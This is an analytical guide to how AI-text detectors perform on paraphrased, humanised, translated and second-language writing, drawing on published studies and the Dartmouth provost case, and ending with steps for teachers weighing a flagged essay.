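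A score of 96% is consistent with that reply. Pangram can give very high scores to text whose ideas came entirely from a human author, as it did with the refined abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study. The score also doesn't show whether he broke a rule, because that depended on what each publication allowed and what he had disclosed.

According to Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), the advisory committee that investigated Schnell compared publishers' policies with his emails and with logs from the college's Claude account. It did not use Pangram or any other AI tool. In the logs for one chemistry paper, he asked Claude to correct the manuscript files and, if necessary, generate new figures. The journal required authors to disclose such use, but he had not. He told the college president that he had relied on older instructions to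 authors and that disclosure "would have been the best approach".

The committee concluded that he had used AI to "meaningfully alter" his writing, had broken the disclosure rules of two publications and had not been forthcoming about it. He resigned, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). The committee could read his requests to Claude because he had made them through a college account. He did not hand over the logs from his personal accounts, so the committee could not establish everything he had asked a model to do.

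## Judging text that has been paraphrased

A student can have a chatbot write an essay and then use a second program to reword it. The reworded essay keeps the chatbot's argument but replaces many of its words, and a detector relies only on the words. Students also reword their own writing with grammar checkers and translation programs, so a fair test of detectors on paraphrased text has to include that writing too.

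### Why rewording changes a score

Likelihood detectors rely on models' tendency to generate probable words, and a synonym is usually less probable than the word it replaces. Suppose an AI passage has an average log probability of −3.0 per token, which is a perplexity of 20. A program then replaces one token in five, each time swapping a token with a probability of 0.2 for one with a probability of 0.01. Each swap lowers the log probability by 3.0, so the average falls by 0.6 and the perplexity rises to about 37. Human passages averaged about 32 in Janga and Zhan's tests.

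The same program affects human writing less, because people have often already chosen a less likely word. Replacing a word of probability 0.02 with one of probability 0.01 lowers the log probability by only 0.7. Shill and Nandi found this difference when they swapped about a fifth of the words in human and AI texts for synonyms. Both groups' Binoculars scores moved towards "human", but the AI texts' scores moved more than twice as far. At a threshold set for an FPR of 1%, Binoculars caught 74% of the AI texts before the swap and 30% after it.

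A trained classifier fails for another reason. If the AI examples it was trained on all came straight from chatbots, a reworded essay may not look much like any of them. Replacing single words changes a text less than rewriting whole sentences does. In the same test, synonyms hardly changed the AUROC of two trained classifiers, though the share of AI texts that one of them, RADAR, detected fell from 24% to 16%.

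### DIPPER and the first tests

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built DIPPER, a model that rewords whole paragraphs and can reorder their content. They trained it on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novel. They then used it to reword 300-token passages written by three language models, and set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%.

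On text from GPT-2, the strongest rewording cut the share of AI-written passages that DetectGPT detected from 70.3% to 4.6%. The share fell from 13.9% to 1.2% for GPTZero and from 21.6% to 14.8% for OpenAI's classifier. Most of the reworded passages kept their meaning, according to a program that compares the meanings of texts. About 94% were at least as close to the original as two human translations of the same paragraph are to each other on average.

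The usually quoted figure of 70.3% describes DetectGPT on its easiest material. On text from the newest model in the test, text-davinci-003, DetectGPT caught nothing at a false positive rate of 1% even before the rewording, and GPTZero caught 7%, so rewording could lower their detection rates on this text only slightly. OpenAI has since withdrawn its classifier, and GPTZero has become a different kind of detector.

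### Checking a text against stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence, retrieval, that doesn't depend on style. The company that runs a chatbot stores everything the chatbot writes. To check an essay, it turns the essay into a list of numbers, y′, that represents its content, and compares this with the list yᵢ for each stored text:

score = the largest value of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|).

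A company that stores its language model's outputs can compare an essay with them and flag any similarity score above a threshold. An exact copy scores 1, and a paraphrase scores somewhat less. The total variation limit on detectors, which depends on how much AI and human writing overlap, doesn't apply here because the store adds information that the essay doesn't contain.

With 15 million stored texts and a false positive rate of 1%, retrieval caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia, down from 90.0% for Wikipedia with one million stored texts. In a larger store, honest writing is more likely to closely match some text, so the threshold has to rise to keep the false positive rate at 1%. A popular chatbot produces far more than 15 million texts. Short answers are also a problem for retrieval, which caught fewer than a quarter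 of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens and did well only from about 50 tokens.

A teacher can't run such a check. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that only the model's owner has the outputs. Krishna and colleagues note that storing the outputs puts users' privacy at risk, and that the check can't cover open models that people run on their own computers.

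A match shows that the chatbot produced similar text, but not who wrote it first. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had a model paraphrase human-written passages, which added the paraphrases to the retrieval detector's store. The detector then flagged the human originals every time. They warn that a malicious teacher could frame a student this way. An honest student could also trigger a match by asking a chatbot to proofread her essay.

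### Paraphrasing the paraphrase

Sadasivan and colleagues also had DIPPER reword its own output several times. Retrieval detected almost all of the 1,000 AI-written news passages after one round, but fewer than 60% after five.

An objection to this kind of result, raised in the survey, is that retrieval may have failed because the fifth version no longer meant the same thing. The student would then be handing in a different and probably worse essay. The evidence on this is mixed. Human raters gave 70% of the passages from all rounds one of the top two marks out of five for keeping the content. The share was 80% in the fourth round and 61% in the fifth, so these ratings are too noisy to show a trend. In a separate check, a model answered 95.5% of questions correctly from passages reworded five times, compared with 97% from the originals. The main facts seem to have survived, even if some of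 the detail was lost.

DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.598 after only one round of paraphrasing, in which a smaller program reworded GPT-2's news passages sentence by sentence. A RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text held up much better, with its TPR at a 1% FPR falling from 100% to about 92%. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that trained detectors may have had an unfair advantage, because their training data could have included the human texts used in the test.

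### Comparing three kinds of detector

A school might prefer trained classifiers to likelihood methods if the classifiers withstand rewording better. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, compared Binoculars, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a set of five simple measures such as word length and variation in sentence length, and a combination of all three. They then put 201 AI texts through a commercial humaniser and tested the detectors on these and 201 human texts.

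| Method | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Five simple measures | 0.721 | 0.668 |
| All three combined | 0.806 | 0.672 |

Binoculars dropped the most, as expected from the argument about probable words. The combination started well ahead but finished level with the simple measures. Shportko and Verbitsky write that RoBERTa showed "almost no degradation", but in their own figures it dropped by 0.099, nearly twice as much as the simple measures.

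The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The "before" scores come from about 73,000 texts and the "after" scores from 402, so part of each drop may come from the difference in texts. No difference between methods after the rewording was statistically significant in the study's test. The study used only one humaniser, and its experiments date from around the beginning of 2025.

### Applying the same edits to human writing

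All of these tests reworded only the AI texts and compared them with untouched human writing. That comparison is unfair because honest students also reword their work. *Attacking Only Half the Data*, the October 2026 study by Shill and Nandi, made the same edits to both human and AI texts. They applied up to 11 kinds of edit to texts from two public collections and ran nine open detectors, with thresholds that flagged 1% of unedited human texts.

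The table shows what one pass through DIPPER did to five of the detectors. The TPR column gives the rates before and after paraphrasing.

| Detector | AUROC, no edits | AUROC, only AI text paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased | TPR | Paraphrased human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 74% → 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 69% → 59% | 20% |
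| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 21% → 6% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 24% → 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 23% → 19% | 7% |

DIPPER leaves marks on the text it rewords, and Binoculars responds to those marks. This is why paraphrasing seems to help Binoculars in the second AUROC column, where only the AI text is paraphrased. The improvement disappears when the human texts are paraphrased too. Across both collections, 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and edit showed a higher AUROC when only the AI text was edited, but none showed a significant gain when both the human and AI texts were edited.

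The Binoculars row also shows why AUROC is a poor guide here. Paraphrasing raised Binoculars' AUROC but lowered its TPR, because it made the AI texts' scores more alike. The lowest scores rose, which improved the overall ranking, but fewer texts reached the very high scores that a strict threshold requires.

The last column matters most to a teacher. On unedited texts, a Binoculars flag multiplies the odds of AI use by about 74. If everyone had put their work through DIPPER, a flag would multiply the odds by only about 5, because Binoculars flags 68% of the paraphrased AI texts and 14% of the paraphrased human ones. If a fifth of submissions were AI-written, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 95% to 55%. A test that paraphrases only the AI texts can't show this, because it leaves the human texts unchanged.

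Adding invisible characters to human texts led the log-likelihood detector to flag 98% of them as AI-written in one collection and all of them in the other. Removing the characters before scoring brought the 98% rate back to 1%. When the edits were misspellings, alternative spellings or missing articles, no detector flagged more than 2% of the human texts.

Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing every text before scoring it, hoping to cancel out whatever a student had done to it. This made detection worse. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on otherwise unedited texts fell from 0.95 to 0.81 because the paraphraser had removed much of the evidence of authorship.

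The study covers only English texts collected by 2024, and none of its nine detectors is a current commercial product. It doesn't show how often Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram flags reworded human writing.

### Translation and grammar tools

Few honest students use DIPPER, but many use a translator or a grammar checker. A student may draft a paragraph in Spanish and have a program translate it into English. The ideas and structure are then hers, but the English wording comes from the program.

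The closest test in Shill and Nandi's study to a student translating their own Spanish draft is back-translation, in which a program translates a text into another language and then back again. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, RADAR flagged 37% of those that had been back-translated. Its AUROC appeared to improve from 0.92 to 0.96 when only the AI texts had been back-translated, but it was 0.55, little better than guessing, when the human texts had been too. Translating a draft once is a different operation, and other detectors may react differently. Still, the result is reason enough to ask about translation before treating a flag as a sign of cheating.

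Grammar tools do anything from correcting commas to rewriting sentences. Shill and Nandi cite an earlier study in which GLTR, an old detector, flagged 6.8% of human texts before light AI editing and 40.9% after it. According to Pangram's own figures, reported by eesel AI, Pangram 4 labelled 0.01% of student writing as fully AI after Grammarly, Apple Intelligence or Gemini had polished it, down from 0.18% for the previous major version. That is reassuring for a school that acts only on the "fully AI" label, but the figure excludes any essays that received an intermediate label, which a stricter school might also investigate.

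Course rules also differ. A Spanish student who submitted a translated essay would break the rules of an English composition course, but perhaps not those of a biology course.

### Why some rewording fails and some succeeds

Published results on paraphrasing seem to contradict each other. In GEDE, the benchmark of student essays, detectors could still detect AI essays that DIPPER had reworded. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of AI abstracts after a commercial humaniser had rewritten them.

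The simplest explanation is that the programs have different aims. DIPPER's developers trained it to paraphrase well, and its output is recognisable as another kind of machine writing. Companies sell humanisers specifically to get text past detectors and can adjust them when detectors improve. Shill and Nandi similarly say that incidental paraphrasing no longer hides AI text from most detectors, but paraphrasing designed to evade detection still does.

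That can't fully explain the difference, because results for humanisers also conflict. In a 2025 comparison of commercial detectors, Pangram caught at least 95% of the text from another humaniser. In an August 2025 statement on humanisers, Pangram (2025) reports catching 90.3% of the output of the same product that defeated it in the 2026 study of abstracts. The humaniser may have changed since then. The abstracts were also short and technical, and the company doesn't describe the texts behind its figure. Whatever the cause, a detection rate for humanised text can go out of date within a year.

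Detection also depends on the starting text. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) took 92 passages by US federal agencies, had chatbots rewrite them in a stereotypical AI style and then put the rewrites through an open humaniser. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.54 on the rewrites and 0.65 on the humanised versions, so the humaniser made the AI text slightly easier to detect. Still, Binoculars and three other standard detectors caught only 5% to 20% of the humanised text at a false positive rate of 5%.

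### Training detectors on reworded text

A detector's maker can respond to paraphrasing by adding reworded AI text to the training data, and Turnitin has announced several such changes. According to its release notes, *AI writing detection model*, the company began in December 2023 to detect AI text reworded by a "word spinner", and gave it a separate category in July 2024. On 27 August 2025 it added detection of "AI bypasser tools", its name for humanisers. Two further updates, in October 2025 and February 2026, were meant to catch more AI text "while maintaining a low false positive rate". The notes give no rate for any of these changes.

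Whether such an update raises false flags depends partly on how the detector uses it. A set of university slides, *AI Paraphrasing Detection in Turnitin* (2026), describes a two-step design in which one model scores each sentence as human or AI, and a second looks for paraphrasing only in text that the first has marked as AI. The second model therefore can't flag writing that the first has scored as human, even if it is a reworded AI essay. To catch more of those essays, the company has to make the first model more sensitive, which can also lead it to flag more honest writing.

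Mills describes a possible example in *A brief update*. Mills teaches writing at the College of Marin and uses Turnitin alongside drafts and meetings with students. In autumn 2025 Turnitin flagged significantly more essays than before, and after many of the meetings Mills apologised and agreed that the flag was wrong. Mills wonders whether a change to paraphrase detection was responsible. The timing fits, since the bypasser update came out just before the term. But Mills gives no counts, and a student who can discuss an essay well may still have used AI for some of it. The increase may also have come from more students using AI grammar tools. Mills asks for independent testing of every update, which would be better evidence than any teacher's experience.

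Pangram says that several of its internal models detect humanised text almost perfectly, but that it does not release them because they wrongly flag more human writing. The released version caught over 90% of the text from each of 20 rewording tools, including 97.6% for DIPPER. Pangram says most of the text it missed was too garbled to pass as normal English, which a teacher would notice.

Later versions of Pangram may make fewer errors of both kinds. Pangram (2026), the model card for version 3.3, reports better detection of humanised text and fewer false flags on non-native English. For version 4, eesel AI lists the company's own figures, which are a detection rate of 98.83% for humanised text across 13 tools and a false positive rate of 0.0041%. Better training can reduce both errors, so catching more humanised text need not mean wrongly accusing more students. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero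 flagged any human passages in Epoch AI's independent test.

However, those passages were unedited, and Pangram measured its 0.0041% figure on ordinary web pages. Neither figure covers human writing that a translator or a humaniser has reworded, which is the human writing that detectors trained on reworded AI text are most likely to flag falsely. For Turnitin, the only evidence is the company's assurance and reports like Mills's.

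### What a low score is worth

A low score does not show that a student wrote the work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 97% of unaltered AI text with an FPR of 1%. If nobody uses a humaniser, the detector misses six AI essays, and under 1% of the unflagged essays are AI-written. Now suppose students run half of the 200 AI essays through a humaniser, which cuts the TPR on those essays to 3%. The detector then misses 100 AI essays, and 11% of the unflagged essays are AI-written. The share of flags that are correct falls only slightly, from 96% (194 of 202) to 93% (100 of 108).

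If a teacher already suspects a student of using such a humaniser, a low score is very weak evidence that the student did not use one, because the detector would give low scores to 97% of humanised essays and 99% of honest ones.

Humanisers may introduce errors that a teacher can check for. Wang, Zhu and Chen found that each of 11 commercial humanisers changed or dropped at least one number, date, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases. A teacher can compare a quotation with its source and ask the student about any difference, though students also misquote sources on their own.

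A detector can be more likely to flag a student who used AI less. In tests by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged most abstracts that a model had only refined, but hardly any that a model had written and a humaniser had then reworded.

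## Checking which writers are wrongly flagged

A detector with a low average FPR can still flag some groups of honest writers far more often than others. Here, a detector is fair if honest writers in every group face the same FPR. Suppose 1,000 students each submit one honest essay, and the detector's FPR is 1% for 900 of them and 10% for the other 100. It wrongly flags 9 students in the larger group and 10 in the smaller one. The overall FPR is only 1.9%, but the smaller group receives more than half of the false flags despite being a tenth of the students.

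A group's false positive rate can't exceed the overall false positive rate divided by the group's share of the honest writers. If the overall rate is 1.9% and the group makes up a tenth of the honest writers, the group's rate can be at most 19%.

Equal FPRs do not make flags equally reliable, because the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common AI use is in each group. If it is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect detector can't give both the same FPR, the same TPR and equally reliable flags. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) cites general proofs of this kind from fairness research. For misconduct cases, equal FPRs seem the better standard, because an honest student's risk should not depend on how many others in the group cheat.

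### The 2023 test on TOEFL essays

The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones.

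The researchers then asked ChatGPT to enhance the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, and the average flag rate fell to 11.6%. (The published figures are as Schnell gives them. The preprint has 61.2% before the rewording and 11.8% after.) When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their flag rate rose from 5% to 57%.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity. Second-language writers tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, which makes their text more predictable to a language model. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

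Comparing the two groups gives only weak evidence about the effect of language itself. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and the American ones from a collection for research on automated marking, so the writers also differed in age and task. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, criticises a habit of looking for unfairness only in writers' attributes, such as language status, when the conditions of writing may also matter.

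The vocabulary experiment is more informative because it compares each essay with an edited version of itself. It shows that wording can greatly change these detectors' scores. But ChatGPT may have changed more than the vocabulary, and the 11.6% isn't strictly an FPR because ChatGPT had edited every essay.

Students should not take the experiment as advice, because Pangram and GPTZero often flag text that a model has refined. Using a chatbot to sound more like a native speaker makes a flag from those products more likely.

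### Whether several flags confirm one another

A teacher who doubts one detector's result can't confirm it just by running a second, because detectors can make the same mistake. In Liang and colleagues' test, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays.

If the errors had been independent and every detector had an FPR of 61.3%, the chance that all seven would flag the same honest essay would be

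0.613⁷ = 0.033,

or about three essays in 91. The seven detectors probably had different FPRs, but for a given average the product is largest when all the rates are equal, so three is the most that independence would predict. At the other end, two essays escaped every detector, where independence would predict at most 0.1. The detectors were therefore tending to fail on the same essays. Anyone who multiplied their error rates would have put the chance of seven false flags at 3% when it was really 20%.

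One likely reason is that most of the seven relied on GPT-2, so plain wording would have affected them in the same way. Detectors with different designs may share fewer errors. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested three web tools on 72 researchers' abstracts. ZeroGPT wrongly flagged 12 of them and the web tool called DetectGPT flagged 23. Both tools flagged three of the same abstracts; about four would be expected if their errors were independent. A flag from a second tool can therefore add evidence, but a teacher can't know how much without testing both tools on the same human texts.

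### Detectors trained on exam essays

Jiang and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion from Liang and colleagues. They built detectors for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, from 10,000 essays by real test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, covering 50 questions. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) reports that the best detector was nearly 100% accurate on essays kept back for testing and showed no evidence of bias against non-native English speakers.

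These detectors also used GPT-2 perplexity, so using perplexity does not always produce a large gap. Jiang and colleagues combined it with measures of grammar, vocabulary and organisation, and trained the detectors on the kind of essay they would judge. A detector trained this way can learn that predictable wording is common in human-written exam essays. High accuracy also limits the possible gap, because a detector that makes hardly any errors can't make many on one large group.

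Zu and colleagues, at the testing organisation ETS, trained eight detectors and tested them on 1,000 human essays kept back from training. The essays came from an English proficiency test in which candidates had 10 minutes at a test centre to write at least 100 words. Four RoBERTa classifiers wrongly flagged between 1 and 9 of the essays, and four simpler classifiers flagged between 14 and 41. These FPRs, 0.1% to 4.1%, are far below 61%, although the essays were short and came from people taking an English test.

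A detector's false positive rate depends on the human writing and the threshold, so it stays the same when students change chatbots. It can change when the developer retrains the detector. A RoBERTa classifier trained only on GPT-4 essays missed 192 of 1,000 GPT-3.5 essays and wrongly flagged three human ones. The version trained on essays from both models missed almost none but wrongly flagged nine human essays.

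These results don't establish equal treatment, because Zu and colleagues had no separate figures for native speakers and left fairness between groups to later work. The results also may not apply to general-purpose detectors. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, points out that an exam's fixed questions, supervised conditions and large supply of authentic answers let a tester measure false positives with some confidence. A commercial detector has to judge essays on any subject, written under unknown conditions. ETS's results show that large gaps can be avoided, but a school can't assume that its own detector avoids them.

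### English learners in American schools

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) used a much larger and better matched collection of 41,743 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by pupils still learning English. They ran 16 open detectors on the essays and allowed for length, perplexity, gender, ethnicity and economic status.

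Ten detectors were significantly more likely to classify an English learner's essay as AI-written, two were significantly less likely, and four showed no clear difference. With so many essays, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the researchers also measured how much of each detector's predictable error came from learner status. That share was both statistically significant and at least 5% for only four detectors.

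The more accurate detectors tended to show less bias. Desklib, the most accurate, had an AUROC of 0.994 on a related test, and its average scores for learners and other pupils differed by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ghostbuster had an AUROC of 0.667 and a gap of 0.143. But some very poor detectors had small gaps too. Average scores are also an imperfect guide to who gets flagged, because a small difference near the top of the scale can matter a lot when the threshold is strict.

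Seven detectors flagged non-White English learners significantly more than other pupils, but only one did so for White learners. Stowe and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem mainly affects non-White learners. But the collection had 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White ones, so a gap of the same size would more easily reach statistical significance in the larger group. Results for individual ethnic groups give their interpretation some further support, since most detectors were more likely to flag Asian and Pacific Islander pupils and less likely to flag Black pupils.

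Three experienced human judges showed no significant bias, but each judged too few human essays to reveal a modest one. Their accuracy was also only between 45% and 53%, about what guessing would give.

### GPTZero on second-language writing

Stowe and colleagues did not test any major commercial product. Pratama did, using 36 abstracts by authors at institutions in English-speaking countries and 36 by authors at institutions elsewhere, all from articles published by 2021.

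| Tool | Native-English group wrongly flagged | Non-native group wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| ZeroGPT | 7 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| DetectGPT | 10 of 36 | 13 of 36 |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance, but the differences between the tools are too large for that. ZeroGPT and DetectGPT were unsafe for everyone, including native speakers. GPTZero flagged none of 36 abstracts, which is encouraging but imprecise, because a tool with a false positive rate of 8% would do the same about one time in 20.

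A gap did appear once AI had edited the abstracts. Pratama asked ChatGPT and Gemini to make each one clearer, which gave 72 edited versions per group. GPTZero rated 25% of the non-native group's versions as 100% AI, compared with 11% of the native group's. Average scores were 44.6% for the non-native group and 30.7% for the native group.

Pratama calls this a clear bias. The models may instead have had more to change in the non-native authors' abstracts, so that more of the final wording really was AI-written. The study did not measure how much of each abstract the models changed. The reported significance (p = 0.036) is also overstated, because the calculation treats the two edited versions of an abstract as unrelated. Whatever the cause, a school that permits AI editing but acts on "100% AI" labels could put second-language students at greater risk.

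An author's institution is also a poor guide to their first language. Discussing a similar study in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, Du and Koga (2025) note that many authors at American institutions grew up or trained elsewhere. In that study, 97% to 100% of the unpolished originals were correctly classified as human, but 75% to 85% were flagged after ChatGPT polished them.

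The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues analysed allow a tighter estimate, because about half of the applicants came from institutions abroad. Even if all of GPTZero's high-confidence false flags in its worst year (0.3% of essays) fell on those applicants, their FPR would be only about 0.6%. For Pangram's "AI" label, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.2%. If the programme also counted "Mixed" labels, the limit would rise to 5.6%, so there could be a serious gap between these applicants and the others.

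Some of those applicants were native speakers, and people applying for an American master's degree probably write better English than many first-year students. The limits therefore don't show how these products treat a beginner's coursework.

### The same manuscripts before and after editing

When studies compare groups of writers, something other than language could always have caused the gap. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, instead compared texts by non-native English speakers with the versions that native-speaking editors returned. They obtained 135,389 such pairs from Wordvice, an editing service that employs one of the authors. Just over half were academic texts, and most of the others were admissions essays.

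The two versions have the same author, subject and argument, so none of these can explain a change in the score. Length is also unlikely to explain it, since the median document changed in length by fewer than seven words. The company's rules allowed editors to use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors but not for rewriting.

The researchers ran 13 open detectors on both versions. The table gives results for eight of them on the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as human-written. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a positive change means editing made the text look more like AI writing.

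| Detector | FPR before editing | FPR after editing | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% | +0.001 |
| Log-likelihood | 99.6% | 99.7% | +0.006 |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% | +0.018 |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% | −0.044 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% | +0.038 |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% | −0.130 |
| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% | −0.021 |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% | +0.003 |

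The same edits made texts score as more human on MAGE, RADAR and BiScope, and as more AI-like on Fast-DetectGPT and RoBERTa. Heavier editing usually produced a larger change. MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 in the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.214 in the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes, so it would be a poor predictor of the change in one student's essay score.

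We can learn little from the FPRs themselves about how these methods would perform in a school. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without first calibrating on human texts. For log-likelihood, their formula flags any text with an average log probability above −5, which corresponds to a perplexity below about 148. Human passages in Janga and Zhan's tests had an average perplexity of about 32, so this cut-off should produce an FPR near 100%.

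The near-zero rate for Binoculars is also doubtful. The published formula gives higher AI scores to higher ratios, but in the original method a low ratio indicates AI writing. Unless the researchers had already inverted the ratio, they were flagging the text that the original method treats as human. The paper also gives two sets of FPRs for some detectors. MAGE's FPR before editing is 21.9% in one set and 16.7% in the other, though editing lowers it in both.

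The changes in false positive rate depend on the cut-off, because editing can't raise a rate that is already 100%. Park and colleagues argue that they don't, but that is true only of the changes in score. The dependable finding is that human editing raises scores on some detectors and lowers them on others.

The study also can't show whether detectors flag second-language writers more than native speakers, because it has no texts that native speakers wrote themselves. The edited manuscripts can't fill that gap because second-language authors wrote them, even though they also reflect an editor's habits.

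Its results complicate Liang and colleagues' explanation that second-language writing is flagged because it is too predictable. Editing by a native speaker should then make the writing less predictable, but it moved log-likelihood scores slightly towards AI, probably because it removed mistakes, which are hard to predict. In "we discussed about the results", for example, a language model gives "about" a low probability, so deleting it makes the sentence more predictable. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, which makes writing less predictable. A second-language essay can therefore be more or less predictable than a native speaker's, depending on whether its plain vocabulary or its unusual errors have more effect.

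In *The impact of falsely detecting AI-generated text on academic assessment*, Waked, Abdelsalam and colleagues (2024) submitted handwritten exams from an introductory university writing course to several detectors. Exams with higher grades tended to get more false flags. This may be because better students made fewer of the mistakes that mark a text as human, or because they organised their essays more conventionally, or both.

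*Amplifying, Not Learning* proposes a more general cause, which is that even trained detectors largely measure how typical a text is. If so, a developer could not stop a detector from penalising typical prose without making it much worse at detecting AI. False flags can still be rare, as the low FPRs on admissions and exam essays show, but measuring typicality might explain which honest writers are flagged.

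### Students with disabilities

There is very little evidence on neurodivergent students, such as those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) provides some data on disability in general. The researchers ran four open detectors on American school essays, including 3,996 by students recorded as having a disability and 3,400 by students without one. They work for the company behind Grammarly, which offers its own detector.

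The paper reports "recall" for each group. Based on its discussion, this appears to mean the share of human texts that the detector correctly classified as human. If so, the false positive rate (FPR) is one minus recall.

| Detector | Implied FPR, students with a disability | Implied FPR, students without |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 19% | 16% |
| E5 | 81% | 63% |
| RADAR | 35% | 34% |
| ZipPy | 74% | 85% |

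Three detectors wrongly flagged students with disabilities more often than other students, and one did so less often. These figures are uncertain because Basu and colleagues say they evaluated only human-written texts but report precision well below 1, which would be impossible under this reading of recall if every text were human.

A more basic problem is that one yes-or-no label covers every disability. A physical impairment may have no effect on a student's prose, while autism and dyslexia may affect it in different ways. With the conditions combined, a large gap in false flags for one of them could go unnoticed, or there may be no gap at all. None of the studies described here gives a separate FPR for any neurodivergent group, so it is plausible but unproven that detectors flag autistic students more often.

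Writing aids could lead detectors to flag some groups of writers more often than others. A dyslexic student may have permission to use software that corrects or rephrases sentences, and current detectors often flag text that AI has rewritten. The flag might correctly identify AI wording in the essay and still lead to an unfair accusation.

### Whether the 61% figure still applies

People still quote the 2023 result as if it described detectors in general. In June 2026, Working Educators' *Stanford's 2023 TOEFL AI Detection Study Still Matters* called the study's central finding "the most important data point teachers can know about AI detection". *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, gives a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native speakers across six studies. It concludes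 that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation on a single submission.

Neither 61% nor 55.7% is a reasonable estimate of the false positive rate for current versions of GPTZero or Pangram. GPTZero cleared all 36 of Pratama's abstracts by non-native speakers, which it would have had practically no chance of doing at a rate of 61%. Results on the admissions essays suggest that the rate for its high-confidence AI label is probably below 1%. Liang and colleagues warned that their sample was small and that detectors based on newer models might behave differently. The review's conclusion also treats every flag as an accusation, though a flag need not be one.

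The 2023 figure is still a useful warning about untested tools, because a free website may still use an old perplexity method. Two of the three tools that Pratama tried wrongly flagged between 14% and 36% of each group's abstracts. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that detectors are biased against second-language writers, or a claim that the problem has been solved.

A smaller gap could easily remain in the best products. If a detector's FPR is 0.1% for native speakers and 1% for second-language students, its average FPR will look excellent, but the second group will face ten times the risk of being wrongly flagged. Such a gap is hard to find. To have about an 80% chance of distinguishing FPRs of 1% and 5%, a tester needs roughly 300 essays known to be human-written from each group. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.5% takes about 3,000 from each group.

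A university could collect such essays from supervised exams, giving both groups the same questions so that differences in the task aren't mistaken for effects of language. It would also have to record students' first language directly, because nationality and previous institution are poor substitutes. The results would apply only to the detector version and threshold tested. Other groupings, such as discipline, are worth checking too, since Pangram flagged AI-edited theology abstracts more often than AI-edited chemistry abstracts.

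## Deciding what to do with a score

A teacher with a flagged essay can check several things before deciding that the student broke a rule. The first three steps below take only a few minutes and may show that there is nothing to raise with the student.

1. Check that the tool suits the text. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, a guide for staff, suggests using the detector only on pieces of more than 300 words, concentrating on scores of 20% or more, and relying on the result for the whole piece instead of single sentences. It would be a mistake to paste four short answers into one file to get past the minimum length.
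2. Find the tool's false-positive rate on similar writing. The Melbourne guide advises care with tasks and disciplines that call for formulaic expression. A teacher goes wrong by applying a rate that a company measured on web pages to the methods section of a lab report. If nobody has measured the rate on such writing, the strength of the flag is unknown.
3. Ask what AI help the rules allowed, using the instructions that the student actually received. The mistake here is to treat a correct flag as a breach when the rules permit AI editing.
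4. Seek process evidence, such as notes, drafts, version history and the names of any tutors. It is unfair to ask for records that nobody told students to keep and then count their absence as an admission.
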